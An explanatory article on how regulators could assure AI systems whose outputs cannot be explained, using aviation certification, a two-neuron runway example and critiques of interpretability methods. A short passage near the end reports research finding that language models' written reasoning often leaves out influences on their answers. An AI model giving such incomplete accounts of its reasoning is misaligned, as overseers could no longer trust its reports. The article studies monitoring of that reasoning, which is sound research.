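# Regulatory assurance of AI systems whose outputs cannot be explained

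## What do regulators mean by explanation, verification and assurance?

Regulatory assurance is the process by which the maker of a safety-related system gives a regulator good grounds to believe that the system's risks are acceptable. Aircraft, medical devices and railway signals all go through a form of it before they enter service. Much of the evidence has traditionally been the designer's explanation of how the system works and which requirement each part serves. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) states that conventional methods assume a designer who can explain every aspect of the design. This approach therefore does not suit AI systems that learn their behaviour from data.

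Engineers, lawyers and regulators disagree about what could replace that explanation, partly because they use the same words in different senses. Most of the vocabulary is older than AI and can be introduced using a household smoke alarm as an example.

### Verification, validation and assurance

Verification means showing that a system meets its stated requirements. For example, a smoke alarm has to reach 85 decibels at three metres, and an engineer can check whether a given model does so with a sound meter. Validation means showing that the requirements, and the system that meets them, suit the intended use, which for a smoke alarm is waking people in a fire.

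An alarm can pass one of these checks and fail the other. The BBC's *Smoke alarms 'fail to wake children'* describes a trial by Niamh Nic Daeid, a forensic scientist at the University of Dundee, and Dave Coss, a fire officer. They tested standard alarms at night in the homes of 34 children aged two to 13, six times for each child, and 27 of the children slept through all six tests. The problem seems to be the pitch. *Optimizing smoke alarm signals* (Smith, Kistamgari and Splaingard, 2020) compares new results for adults with the group's earlier results for children aged five to 12. With the high-pitched tone found in many homes, the median adult woke in two seconds, while the median child was still asleep after 300. With a low tone or a woman's voice, the median child woke in four seconds. More measurements with a sound meter would not have revealed this. The remedy is a different requirement,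 and the US standard for sleeping areas has specified the low tone since 2014. Coss pointed out in the University of Dundee's *BBC Watchdog Live showcases University smoke alarm research* (2019) that British legislation had no separate requirement for children.

Engineers often use two questions to distinguish verification from validation. In NASA's *SEH 5.0 Product Realization*, a chapter of the agency's engineering handbook, the question for verification is "Was the end product realized right?" and the question for validation is "Was the right end product realized?" Verification tests compare the product with an approved list of requirements under controlled conditions, while validation tests put it in a realistic setting with typical users.

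In *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, the computer scientist John Rushby (2017) divides validation and verification into two claims each. Validation has to support the claims that the requirements capture what the customer wants and that the designers' assumptions about the world are true. Verification has to support the claims that the specification satisfies the requirements and that the finished product satisfies the specification. The smoke alarm's weak point is the assumption that a sound of that loudness and pitch wakes a sleeper. This assumption held for 149 of the 150 adults whom Smith and colleagues tested, but it is false for most children.

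Assurance is the wider term. It means justified confidence, backed by evidence a third party can examine, that a system's risks are acceptable, where risk combines how bad a failure would be with how often it happens. This confidence is less than proof. Rushby remarks that only the omniscient could know the four claims to be true, so the practical aim is well-founded belief. The UK technology department's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (DSIT, 2025) emphasises third-party examination and gives outside firms a particular role in checking developers' work.

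An assurance case is a written account of the grounds for confidence in a system. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as a reasoned, auditable artifact that supports a claim through argument, evidence and explicit assumptions. Safety engineers use the term safety case. The British Ministry of Defence's definition, quoted by Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, requires such a case to show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". For the smoke alarm, the main claim would be that it wakes the occupants of a house in time for them to leave. The argument would have three steps (smoke reaches the sensor, the sensor sets off the horn, the horn wakes the sleeper), each supported by test results and stated assumptions. An assessor could see that the last step doesn't account for the sleeper's age without opening the alarm.

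Some industries instead list the required evidence in advance. DO-178C, the guidance for software on civil aircraft, contains 71 objectives, and Rushby notes that all of them concern verification. Either way, the maker submits the evidence to an authority for audit, a step engineers call certification.

### A network that finds runways

The smoke alarm has no machine-learned components. A more demanding example is a camera system that helps an aircraft land, and *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes one such design. A neural network takes each camera image and estimates the positions of the runway's four corners, along with its own uncertainty. Conventional software then tracks the corners from frame to frame and calculates the aircraft's position, which supplements satellite navigation and the radio beams of the instrument landing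 system. These later steps all depend on the corners, and *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) warns that detection errors could compromise the whole guidance system.

Airbus and the company Daedalean have built detectors of this kind. Daedalean has published research with the American and European aviation authorities, but according to *LARD* (2023), which introduced a public set of runway images, neither company has disclosed its networks or training data. A successor, *LARD 2.0* (2026), offers enhanced datasets and a benchmark for comparing detectors.

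A neural network is a long calculation. It takes the brightness of every pixel, multiplies and adds these numbers using a large set of adjustable values called weights, and produces eight numbers, two coordinates for each corner. At first the weights are arbitrary, so the predicted corners are too. To train the network, engineers collect many images whose true corners they already know. For each image, a formula called the cost function measures how far the output is from the true corners, and an algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the cost. After enough repetitions, the outputs are close to the true corners. The engineers then test the network on images they kept out of training and, if the results satisfy them, freeze the weights. After that, the same image always produces the same output.

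Freezing a model matters to regulators because it gives them a definite object to approve. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, limits the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning (2024) to models that are "frozen" at the time of approval. The FAA also separates "learned AI", which does not change after it leaves the designer, from "learning AI", which keeps changing in service. The agency still regards the latter as a research topic. "Learned system" here always means a frozen one. Both agencies are still developing their guidance. EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper for comment in June, which adds material on further techniques and more autonomous systems.

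### Three things people ask for

Someone who wants the runway detector explained may want to know why it was designed the way it was, why it gave a particular answer, or how often its answers are right. Public discussion of "explainable AI" tends not to distinguish between these three questions.

A design explanation gives the reason for each part of a system and the requirement that the part serves. An engineer writing the detector by hand might include a step that picks out straight edges, because runways have straight sides, and a step that discards pairs of edges that do not converge, because the sides of a runway appear to converge from an approaching aircraft. A reviewer can follow the documented links between requirements and steps in both directions, which engineers call traceability. The team behind the neural network can explain why it outputs four corners and why a tracker comes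 after it, but not why a given weight has its value, because no one on the team chose it.

An output explanation is an account of why a system gave a particular answer to a particular input. For example, the detector might place the near left corner well to the right of its true position on an evening approach. Perhaps low sun washed out the painted edge and the network responded to a taxiway instead. If correct, that account is an output explanation. An engineer could rerun the hand-written program on the same image and see what happened at each step. With a network, engineers often resort to a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has given its answer. One example is a map of the pixels that most influenced the result. Such a map may not describe the computation that took place, and the degree to which it does is called its faithfulness.

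A performance guarantee states how often a system fails, with what confidence and under what conditions, but not why it fails. With invented figures, a guarantee might state that on daylight approaches to paved runways, in visibility of at least five kilometres, the detector misplaces a corner by more than the permitted margin on fewer than one image in 10,000, with 95 per cent confidence. Without the conditions, the guarantee is almost meaningless, because a detector that works by day may fail at night. Engineers call the conditions in which a system is meant to work, and in which tests have shown that it does, its operational design domain. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* applies a related technique, conformal prediction, to runways. The technique enlarges the box that the detector draws around the runway by a margin calculated from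 spare labelled images, so that the enlarged box contains the runway at a rate the engineer has chosen beforehand.

Official definitions of explanation differ. EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an AI application produces its results. This covers both design and output explanations, but not failure rates. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, distinguishes in *What goes into an explanation?* between "outcome-based" explanations of a particular decision and "process-based" explanations of how an organisation governs its system. A firm could give a full process-based explanation without knowing what its model's weights do. *Directions of Technical Innovation for Regulatable AI Systems* distinguishes local explanations, of single decisions, from global ones, which describe a model as a whole. Even a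 good global explanation is not quite a design explanation, because it describes what the trained model does but not whether anyone had a reason for building it that way.

Any of the three can exist without the others. The network with the guarantee above would be well measured but unexplained, and the field is in roughly the same position. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) reports that assurance of a neural network in practice often means testing it on data held out from training, and that a full account of how a deep network works is not yet possible.

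A method can also be easy to explain and still give wrong answers. Take the rule "find the two longest converging lines in the image and call them the sides of the runway". Every reviewer can see the reason for it and retrace any answer it gives, but it will also mistake a motorway for a runway. Real image-processing methods were far more careful, but *LARD* still finds that the earlier work on runways suffers from "multiple limitations". The smoke alarm is a similar case outside aviation. Its designers understand the horn completely, but most of the children in the Dundee trial slept through it.

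An accurate output explanation for one misread image would not show how many other images the detector misreads or why its weights have the values they do. A complete design explanation would not provide an output explanation either. If no recorder kept the camera image, investigators with every design document could still be unable to say why the detector erred on that approach. EASA therefore includes data recording in its assurance framework, partly to support accident investigation.

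### Who needs which

EASA names four groups with an interest in explanations. It finds that developers, certification authorities and people who investigate what the system did afterwards all want great detail about its inner workings, whereas people who work with it in operation, such as pilots and air traffic controllers, want explanations suited to the task at hand. Dividing the groups by level of detail is fair, but it hides differences in what they need the detail for.

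Certifying engineers have traditionally asked for a design explanation because it lets them predict how a system will behave on future flights, including in situations that nobody tested. A performance guarantee could in principle replace the explanation if it justified the same confidence about the same situations. Whether a guarantee can do so is the most contested question in the subject.

The accident investigator has to account for one flight. If he knows only that the detector errs once in 10,000 images, he cannot tell whether this accident was the expected rare failure or the sign of a fault that will soon recur. He needs a faithful output explanation, because a plausible but wrong one would lead to the wrong repair.

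At 200 feet, the pilot has a few seconds to decide whether to rely on the guidance, and a map of influential pixels would only distract her. A clear warning that the network's uncertainty is high, along with earlier training on the conditions in which the system works poorly, would help her more. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of civil aviation directors, says that the level of explanation should fit the safety and operational context.

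When a bank refuses someone's loan application, the model's overall accuracy does not answer her complaint, which is about her own case. In some places the law entitles her to an explanation. One useful form is a counterfactual, which describes the smallest change in her circumstances that would have led the model to approve the loan. What counts as a meaningful explanation varies with the decision, as *Directions of Technical Innovation for Regulatable AI Systems* points out, and sometimes an explanation is the wrong remedy. A person who doubts the result of a COVID test that analyses her voice gains little from a list of the voice features behind it, and would do better to take an ordinary COVID test.

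Of these people, the certifying engineer loses the most when a learned system replaces a designed one, because she relied mainly on an explanation of the design, which nobody can now supply. A regulator could still require one, but a requirement that nobody can check does not effectively protect the public. The remaining questions are whether any explanation drawn from the trained network itself can replace the design explanation and, if none can, what a regulator can verify.

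## Why can't a learned system be explained as engineers explain conventional designs?

Engineers seeking approval for a new aircraft work down from the whole machine to individual lines of code, recording a reason at each step. When a network learns from data, nobody writes the last step, which several of the standard checks depend on.

### From the aircraft to the code

An aircraft requirement might be that the aircraft must land on the runway. To meet it, the designers might set a system requirement that a guidance system warn the pilot when the aircraft strays too far from the runway's centreline. The system needs a piece of software, called an item, to calculate how far the aircraft has strayed. The item requirement could be to take the aircraft's sideways position in metres (negative to the left of the centreline, positive to the right) and output its distance from the centreline, for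 any position up to 50 metres either side. A programmer can meet this requirement with two branches, one that reverses the sign of a negative position and one that outputs any other position unchanged. Engineers then test the item, the system and the aircraft in turn.

Engineers follow DO-178C for software, ARP4754 for aircraft and their systems, and DO-254 for electronic hardware (Bello, Geißler and colleagues, 2024, *Towards certifiable AI in aviation*). The amount of work depends on how much harm a failure could do. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, describes how engineers consider what would happen if each function stopped, malfunctioned or did something unintended, and grade the result from "no effect" to "catastrophic". The accepted rate for a catastrophic failure is about one in a billion flight hours. He derives it from a fleet of 100 aircraft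 that together fly about ten million hours. If each aircraft has 100 possible catastrophic failures and the fleet should never suffer one, each failure can occur no more than about once in a billion hours.

Failure mode and effects analysis is one way to find these dangers. Engineers list the ways each component can fail and trace each failure to its effect on the aircraft. For instance, the position sensor might stick at its last reading, and the pilot would get no warning.

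The worst effect a failure could have determines the software's design assurance level. Level A software has to meet all 71 of DO-178C's objectives, and people who did not develop it must check 33 of them, according to Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*. Level D software has to meet 26 objectives, and level E software doesn't have to meet any.

Many of the objectives concern traceability. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, shows that even at level D the developer needs evidence that the software requirements comply with the system requirements and trace to them, and that the finished code satisfies the software requirements. From level C upwards, the developer also has to justify a layer of more detailed requirements and the software's architecture. At level A, tracing extends to the machine instructions that the compiler produces from the source code.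 Engineers have to separately verify any instructions the compiler adds that trace to nothing in the source, as *Rockwell Collins achieves DO-178 certification using traceability analysis* (Military & Aerospace Electronics) explains.

Structural coverage is a check on the tests. Engineers write tests from the requirements, run them and record which parts of the code the tests exercised. At level A they must show, among other things, that every decision in the code has come out both true and false. Rushby points out that besides making testing thorough, this forces the requirements to be about as detailed as the code and exposes code that doesn't trace to any requirement.

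Suppose the programmer had mistakenly left in a third branch that doubles the position and subtracts 20 when the position is more than 20 metres to the right. At 30 metres the program would output 40. Tests at −10 and 10 metres would both pass, but the coverage record would show that the third branch never ran. An engineer would look for the requirement behind it, find none and remove it.

### A network small enough to work by hand

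Now suppose the team trains a tiny neural network to do the same job. It has two neurons, A and B. Each multiplies the position, x, by a weight, adds a constant and replaces any negative result with zero. Training might arrive at these values, simplified here for easy arithmetic:

A = max(0, 20 − x)

B = max(0, x)

output = A + 2B − 20

| Position (x) | A | B | Output | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
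| −10 | 30 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 30 | 0 | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| 50 | 0 | 50 | 80 | 50 |

The network computes the same function as the faulty three-branch program. It is exactly right up to 20 metres right of the centreline and increasingly wrong beyond that. If no aircraft in the training data strayed further right than 20 metres, the cost function did not measure the network's errors there, so training did not correct them.

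A reviewer cannot trace the number 20 to a requirement. The item requirement mentions 50 metres, and nobody on the team chose 20. According to the FAA, a conventional designer derives each lower-level requirement from the one above and can justify the step, but in a learned system "those links are broken" because the weights take the place of the lowest-level requirements.

The requirement doesn't even determine the weights. If B's incoming weight rises from 1 to 4 and its outgoing weight falls from 2 to 0.5, the output stays the same at every position. Infinitely many sets of weights behave identically, so no requirement about behaviour can explain why a weight has its particular value. A reviewer would notice an unexplained 20 in the hand-written program, but can't find harmful weights in a large network this way because every weight is unexplained.

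Test coverage also fails as a check. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer of Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, notes that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100 per cent coverage. Here, a test at 10 metres gives both neurons a non-zero value and returns the right answer. Requiring tests to take both branches of each decision doesn't help much. The program that runs the network can use the same few lines for every neuron, and their only decision is whether the result is below zero. At −10 metres the result is below zero for B but not for A, so one passing test takes both branches. Every branch has then been tested, but the fault beyond 20 metres remains undetected.

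Testers could instead record which combinations of neurons are at zero. Tests at −10 and 10 would then show a gap, because the combination of A at zero and B active occurs only beyond 20 metres. Two neurons have at most four such combinations, but 100 neurons have up to 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. Brat, in *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, described NASA's research on coverage for neural networks as "early work". A test at 50 metres would also have found the fault, and a careful tester would try both ends of the range. But a camera image has thousands or millions of pixel values, and the ends are much harder to identify.

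Failure mode and effects analysis starts from components that can break, and at 30 metres nothing in the network has broken. Neuron A correctly outputs zero and neuron B correctly outputs 30. An engineer could list the effects of a memory error that corrupts a weight, but the list would not include this fault. To find it, she has to work out what the whole network does: it outputs −x to the left of the centreline, x between the centreline and 20 metres, and 2x − 20 beyond that. This takes a few minutes with two neurons. For larger systems, the FAA warns that anomalous behaviour "may not be identified, or even identifiable". Brat listed two questions on which NASA had no work yet: what characterises a machine learning failure, and how to represent a fault.

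A frozen network gives the same output whenever it receives the same input, so none of this is due to randomness. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that neural networks do not reliably do this, after quoting a European report's remark that the link between requirements and implementation is "statistical rather than deterministic". The argument can hold for chatbots, which often choose their words partly at random. For a frozen network, the link is statistical because it depends on how well the training data happened to determine the behaviour that the requirement describes.

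### The 2021 statement of concerns

The industry had reached a similar conclusion three years before the FAA's roadmap. *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) is a statement of concerns by SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, which writes European standards for aviation equipment. It assesses whether existing standards for aircraft software, hardware and systems are compatible with machine learning. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it concludes that the traditional methods are not sufficient on their own.

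SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, contrasts conventional engineering with machine learning. Conventional engineers start from knowledge, produce designs that other people can read and audit, and write source code that traces to functional requirements. Machine learning engineers start from data, and people cannot directly understand the resulting design or trace it to functional needs. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it also raises more practical concerns: training data may have gaps, unintended behaviour is harder to detect, and conventional systems that receive a network's outputs have to allow for their uncertainty.

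The two bodies have since been drafting a standard to fill the gap, while aviation authorities deal with early applications case by case. The standard's first issue covers only frozen systems trained on labelled examples, and only up to level C, so it excludes functions whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. SAE's first ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee then hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the standard as a draft and now gives a target of 31 December 2026, with supporting documents due in mid-2027. More than five years after the statement, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) still calls the mismatch with DO-178C and ARP4754 a recurring challenge. It cites a review of the proposed remedies that found no single method is enough at every level of criticality.

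### What engineers can still explain

The diagnosis applies to the weights, but people chose the number of neurons, the cost function and when to stop training, and they can give reasons for those choices. They can also document the data. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the European approach, in which developers record the whole process from raw data to finished model so that an auditor can see how each version came about.

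Such records can help reviewers find gaps in the training data. In the runway example, a one-page summary of the data would show that they stop at 20 metres on the right, although the requirement extends to 50 metres on both sides. A reviewer could spot this without examining the model's weights. This works because the example has only one input and everyone knows that it matters. For a camera system, the gap might involve low sun on a wet taxiway, and a summary would reveal it only if someone had thought to record sun angle and surface water.

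Engineers can also use conventional methods for the software and hardware that run the network. The FAA calls this part "entirely traditional", and the draft standard reuses DO-178C and DO-254 for it. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper on a chip design for running networks, treats both documents as key considerations for the compiler that prepares a network for the chip. Some of the work is new, because developers train networks on powerful computers and then move them to smaller ones on board, where the arithmetic may differ slightly. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that engineers must assemble the parts before they can check whether the installed network still matches the trained one.

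But these checks show only that the aircraft's computer carries out the calculation that training produced. For the two-neuron network, an engineer could show with full level A rigour that the computer outputs 40 at 30 metres, as the weights specify. According to the FAA, conventional methods can trace the code to the definition of the network but not to the higher-level requirements.

### How much did anyone explain before?

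Conventional software has often fallen short of the FAA's ideal of a designer who can explain every aspect of a design. For example, Rushby notes that most compilers have not gone through the onerous process of qualification, which is one reason engineers test the compiled program so extensively.

A complete chain of reasons also did not guarantee that the reasons were good. Rushby finds that essentially all failures of flight software came from improper requirements and none from programming errors. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) claims that no recorded commercial crash has been attributed to a failure of software certified under DO-178, but this claim should be read with Rushby's finding in mind. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the flight control software did largely what its requirements specified, and the requirements were dangerously wrong. A reviewer could have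 traced the software's behavior back to those requirements, but the trace would not have shown that they were wrong.

It is also unclear why the conventional process works as well as it does. When Holloway and Graydon tried to reconstruct the argument behind DO-178C, they often found no stated reason why the required evidence should be enough, and had to add the assertion that it was. Rushby concludes that "it is not known exactly how well it works, nor why". In his rough calculation for level A software, the chance of failure is at most the chance that the software contains a dangerous flaw multiplied by the chance that such a flaw causes a failure. From past incidents he puts the overall rate at perhaps one failure in ten million hours, and he supposes that heavy testing of whole aircraft accounts for a factor of 1,000. Requirements, tracing and review would then need to contribute only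 a factor of 10,000. These figures are guesses, but they suggest that testing may have contributed more to safety than the standard reflects.

Bought-in components are the clearest exception to the ideal. DO-178C allows a developer to offer a product's service history in place of some of the usual evidence, and aircraft makers have long used commercial processors whose internal designs they have never seen. A good record is evidence, but it is weaker than it sounds. Rushby, in *Explaining Certification*, gives the example of the Airbus A320 family, which has operated for about 100 million hours without a catastrophic failure of the kind in question. He reckons that this record alone can show only that the failure rate is probably no worse than one in 100 million hours, which is ten times the accepted rate.

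So regulators have accepted parts that nobody explained to them, and a learned system is less novel in this respect than the roadmap implies. But the engineers who designed a bought-in processor decided what each circuit was for, and investigators could ask to see the manufacturer's records after an accident. No such records exist for a network's weights, so any account of what they do has to come from studying the network after training.

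## Can interpretability methods supply the missing explanation?

An engineer can explain the two-neuron network completely from its weights, with one formula for each of three ranges of position. This explanation would satisfy a certifying engineer. It is faithful because it follows from the network's arithmetic, and complete for the property at issue because it covers every position from −50 to 50 metres. It also exposes the fault beyond 20 metres, and a second engineer who has the weights can check it in a few minutes.

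An explanation of a larger network must meet the same three conditions to count as verification evidence. Other uses are less demanding. A developer looking for bugs can work with a clue that is right half the time, because she will investigate it anyway. A regulator who approves a system based on an explanation needs to know that the explanation is true and leaves out nothing important.

### Dividing the credit among the inputs

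Feature attribution is the most common kind of post hoc explanation. It scores each input's contribution to one output. For images, the result is usually a saliency map, which highlights the influential pixels. SHAP, one of the most popular methods, uses a formula from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players.

Suppose a warning system scores urgency as the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres, doubled if there is a crosswind. An aircraft ten metres off in a crosswind scores 20. SHAP requires a baseline for comparison, such as an aircraft two metres off in still air, which scores 2. It changes the inputs from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time, in both possible orders, and averages each input's effect on the score.

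| Order | Effect of distance | Effect of crosswind |
|---|---|---|
| Distance changes first | 2 to 10, or 8 | 10 to 20, or 10 |
| Crosswind changes first | 4 to 20, or 16 | 2 to 4, or 2 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 12 | 6 |

The two values add up to 18, the difference between 20 and 2. Mathematicians call this property completeness, but the term refers only to the sum.

The values depend on the baseline. If the engineer compares the same flight with an aircraft six metres off in still air, distance gets 6 and the crosswind gets 8, so the crosswind now looks more important. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many attribution failures to unstated choices like this. The values also don't predict what would happen if an input changed. In the table the crosswind gets 6, but the score would fall by 10 if the wind dropped. The numbers differ because the two inputs interact. *We Need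 Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) finds that SHAP values connect to the prediction only in models without strong interactions.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the problem is general. The two-neuron network, for example, has a single input, so the attribution has to equal the output minus the average output over the baseline. At ten metres right the output is 10. If the baseline consists of the positions −10 and 10, the average is also 10 and the attribution is zero, even though the output rises by a metre for every metre of drift. If the engineer replaces either position with 30 metres, the average becomes 20 and the attribution becomes −10, although the network's behaviour near ten metres has not changed.

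The theorem covers SHAP, the similar method Integrated Gradients, and any other method that treats separate effects separately and whose values add up in the same way. For any behaviour near the case of interest and any attribution value, there is a model that has both. Someone who sees only the attribution can therefore do no better than guess whether raising an input raises the output. In the worst case, a rule that classifies an increasing model as increasing 80 per cent of the time will also classify a decreasing model as increasing at least 80 per cent of the time.

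Some of the models in the proof would not arise in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight standard datasets. They trained ten networks on each, calculated attributions for 20 examples and compared them with how the output changed when they varied the inputs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing, both for whether an input mattered and for the direction of its effect. Simpler methods based on the local slope of the output did better on tables of data, but not on images. The team recommends changing the input many times and recording the output instead, which is good advice but amounts to testing that a certifying engineer would do anyway.

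Attributions can also change when developers retrain a model. A landing system might receive two nearly identical estimates of the aircraft's position, one from satellites and one from radio beams, and training could lead it to rely on either. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs overlap like this, no ranking of the inputs from a single model can be faithful, stable and complete at once. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared models that made identical predictions and found that their attributions highlighted different inputs in more than a third of cases. These changes matter less for a frozen system, but the developer would have to redo the explanation after every update.

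An easy way to expose an unfaithful method is to apply it to a model with scrambled weights. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, and recalculated the saliency maps. If a map depends on what the network learned, it should change substantially. Some maps did, but those from guided backpropagation, a popular method, barely changed when the upper layers were random. They still showed the outlines of objects, much as a simple edge detector would. On a runway image, such a map would trace the runway's edges and look convincing whatever the network had learned. *Feature salience* (2026) disputes the common assumption that the inputs a method credits strongly are the informative ones.

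Even a faithful explanation may not reveal that a particular decision is wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, give the example of a loan model in which asking for more money appears to improve the chance of approval. An applicant may think this is a mistake, but they prove that even if her intuition is right, the conflict implies only that the model errs somewhere near her case, and most models err somewhere. They reach the same result for counterfactual explanations. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) adds that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to detect errors in data or computation.

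Freiesleben and colleagues find stronger evidence in three sources, none of which requires an explanation of the model: incorrect input data, relevant facts the model did not consider, and disagreement between equally good models. If 30 of 100 models from the same training process would approve the loan and 70 would refuse it, a model picked at random from that process has a chance of roughly 30 per cent or more of deciding wrongly.

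Attribution works better when engineers already know that an output is wrong. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) applied it to language model failures on four benchmarks. For most failures on three of the benchmarks, a map of the input alone showed signs of what had gone wrong.

### Inside the network

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to recover the calculation a network performs. Single neurons are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. A common hypothesis is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using a pattern of activity across many neurons for each concept. Researchers call these patterns features. They often look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild the first one's activity from a few patterns at a time. In a runway detector, they might hope to find one feature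 for edge lights and another for painted numbers.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether autoencoders find the right features. They generated artificial activity by mixing 3,200 known patterns, about 20 at a time, and trained four types of autoencoder on it. In the more realistic version, where some patterns were much more common than others, all four types accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the activity. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the patterns, and the best recovered 43 per cent. The recovered patterns were almost all among the most common. This is a serious gap for safety, because a feature for low sun on a wet taxiway would probably be rare.

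The true features of real language models are unknown, so for these models the team used a relative of the scrambled-weights test. They compared fully trained autoencoders with ones that had some parts held at or near random values. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for how understandable their features were, and the trained ones scored 0.90. When the team edited features to change the model's output in a specific way, the partly random autoencoders scored 0.73 and the trained ones 0.72. High scores on these measures therefore do not show that an autoencoder has found the features the model uses.

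Explaining an output requires working out how features affect one another, as well as listing them. A circuit is a group of components that together perform one computation, and an attribution graph is a diagram of how features affect one another for a single input. Researchers usually draw the graph from a replacement model, which *WASD* (2026) describes as a model where more interpretable components stand in for parts of the original. Each arrow's weight is the activity of one feature multiplied by its effect on the next.

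The graph may describe the replacement model exactly and still be wrong about the original. *DifFRACT* (2026), a study of an image generator, checks for this by switching off one feature in the original model and comparing the change with the graph's prediction. A correct graph of the two-neuron network would predict that switching off neuron B changes nothing at −10 metres and lowers the output by 60 at 30 metres. Anyone with access to the model can repeat such a check, which is an advantage over a saliency map.

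Coverage is harder. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the researchers added components to each graph until those components accounted for 80 per cent of the estimated influence on the answer. One graph for a simple question about an image took 20 minutes on a high-end processor. At that speed, graphs for 10,000 test images would take about 139 days, and each would explain only the model's answer about that image.

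*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) identifies a deeper difficulty with replacement components. Their mathematical form differs from that of the network's own components, so it is hard to predict from them how the network will behave on data unlike those the researchers studied. Certifying engineers want a design explanation so that they can make such predictions. The paper's method instead splits the network's weights into small pieces that add up to the original weights. For each input, it identifies the few pieces that matter, then searches for the most damaging way to remove the others. If the output stays about the same, the remaining pieces are a good candidate for the real mechanism.

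This is a much stricter test than removing pieces at random. The team also used its findings to rewrite by hand the part of a language model that predicts emotions. The model had only four layers and 67 million parameters, while many current language models have more than a thousand times as many parameters. Networks that detect objects in images are often about this size, so the method might suit a runway detector, but the team did not test one.

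Researchers can also make an explanation checkable by turning it into a proof. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) did this for small networks trained to pick the largest of several numbers. Running a network on every possible list would establish its accuracy, but the number of lists grows exponentially with their length. If researchers understand how the network works, their proof can cover many lists at once, just as three formulas cover every position in the two-neuron example. The proof guarantees a minimum accuracy. A poor explanation gives a lower minimum, but the guarantee still holds. As *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out, the guaranteed figure therefore also measures how good the explanation is.

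Such a proof meets all three conditions for the property it covers. But the networks in the 2024 paper had only a single layer and performed a toy task. The main obstacle to extending the proofs to larger networks was that small errors accumulated and had no structure the researchers could exploit.

### A model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Anyone can read this text, and it is easier to follow than a graph. But the text is itself an output of the model, and Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that ordinary training does not require it to reflect the computation that produces the answer.

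Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer by adding a known influence and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25 per cent of cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent. Both models are now old, and a regulator would need a similar measurement for each new model because a reader cannot tell from the text that something is missing.

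*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) compares written reasoning with attribution graphs of the model's internal computation. This could catch some omissions, but the graphs may be unfaithful too. For now, written reasoning is better used as a source of leads. If a model writes that it is ignoring an instruction, its developers should investigate, but reasoning that looks innocent is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

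### The view from certification

People who work on certification have found the same imbalance. Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 experts on explainability and certification between January and March 2024 for *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*. The experts came from the researchers' own networks and had ties to Germany, Austria or Switzerland, so their views may not be typical. Several had used explanation methods to find errors in models, to check during development that a model was behaving plausibly, and to understand their data. They often chose SHAP because it was free and easy to use, although they knew it had been criticised. Other projects had failed because the intended users did not understand the explanations or had no time for them.

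The experts disagreed about the role of explanations in certification. Some expected it to be minor, because they doubted that any method could be robust and comprehensive enough for a complex application. Others, especially those who had used the methods successfully, wanted explanations included as one small piece of evidence alongside testing and formal verification. Almost all of them doubted that explainability could be truly measured. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) gives a reason for this: unlike a prediction, an explanation has no known right answer to compare it with.

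Two of the experts said that certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets a standard but assume that the evidence itself is correct. This is a practical problem for post hoc explanations, which can be wrong even if everyone involved is honest. Either the manufacturer has to vouch for an explanation's accuracy, which current methods hardly allow, or the certifier has to learn enough about the method to check the explanation.

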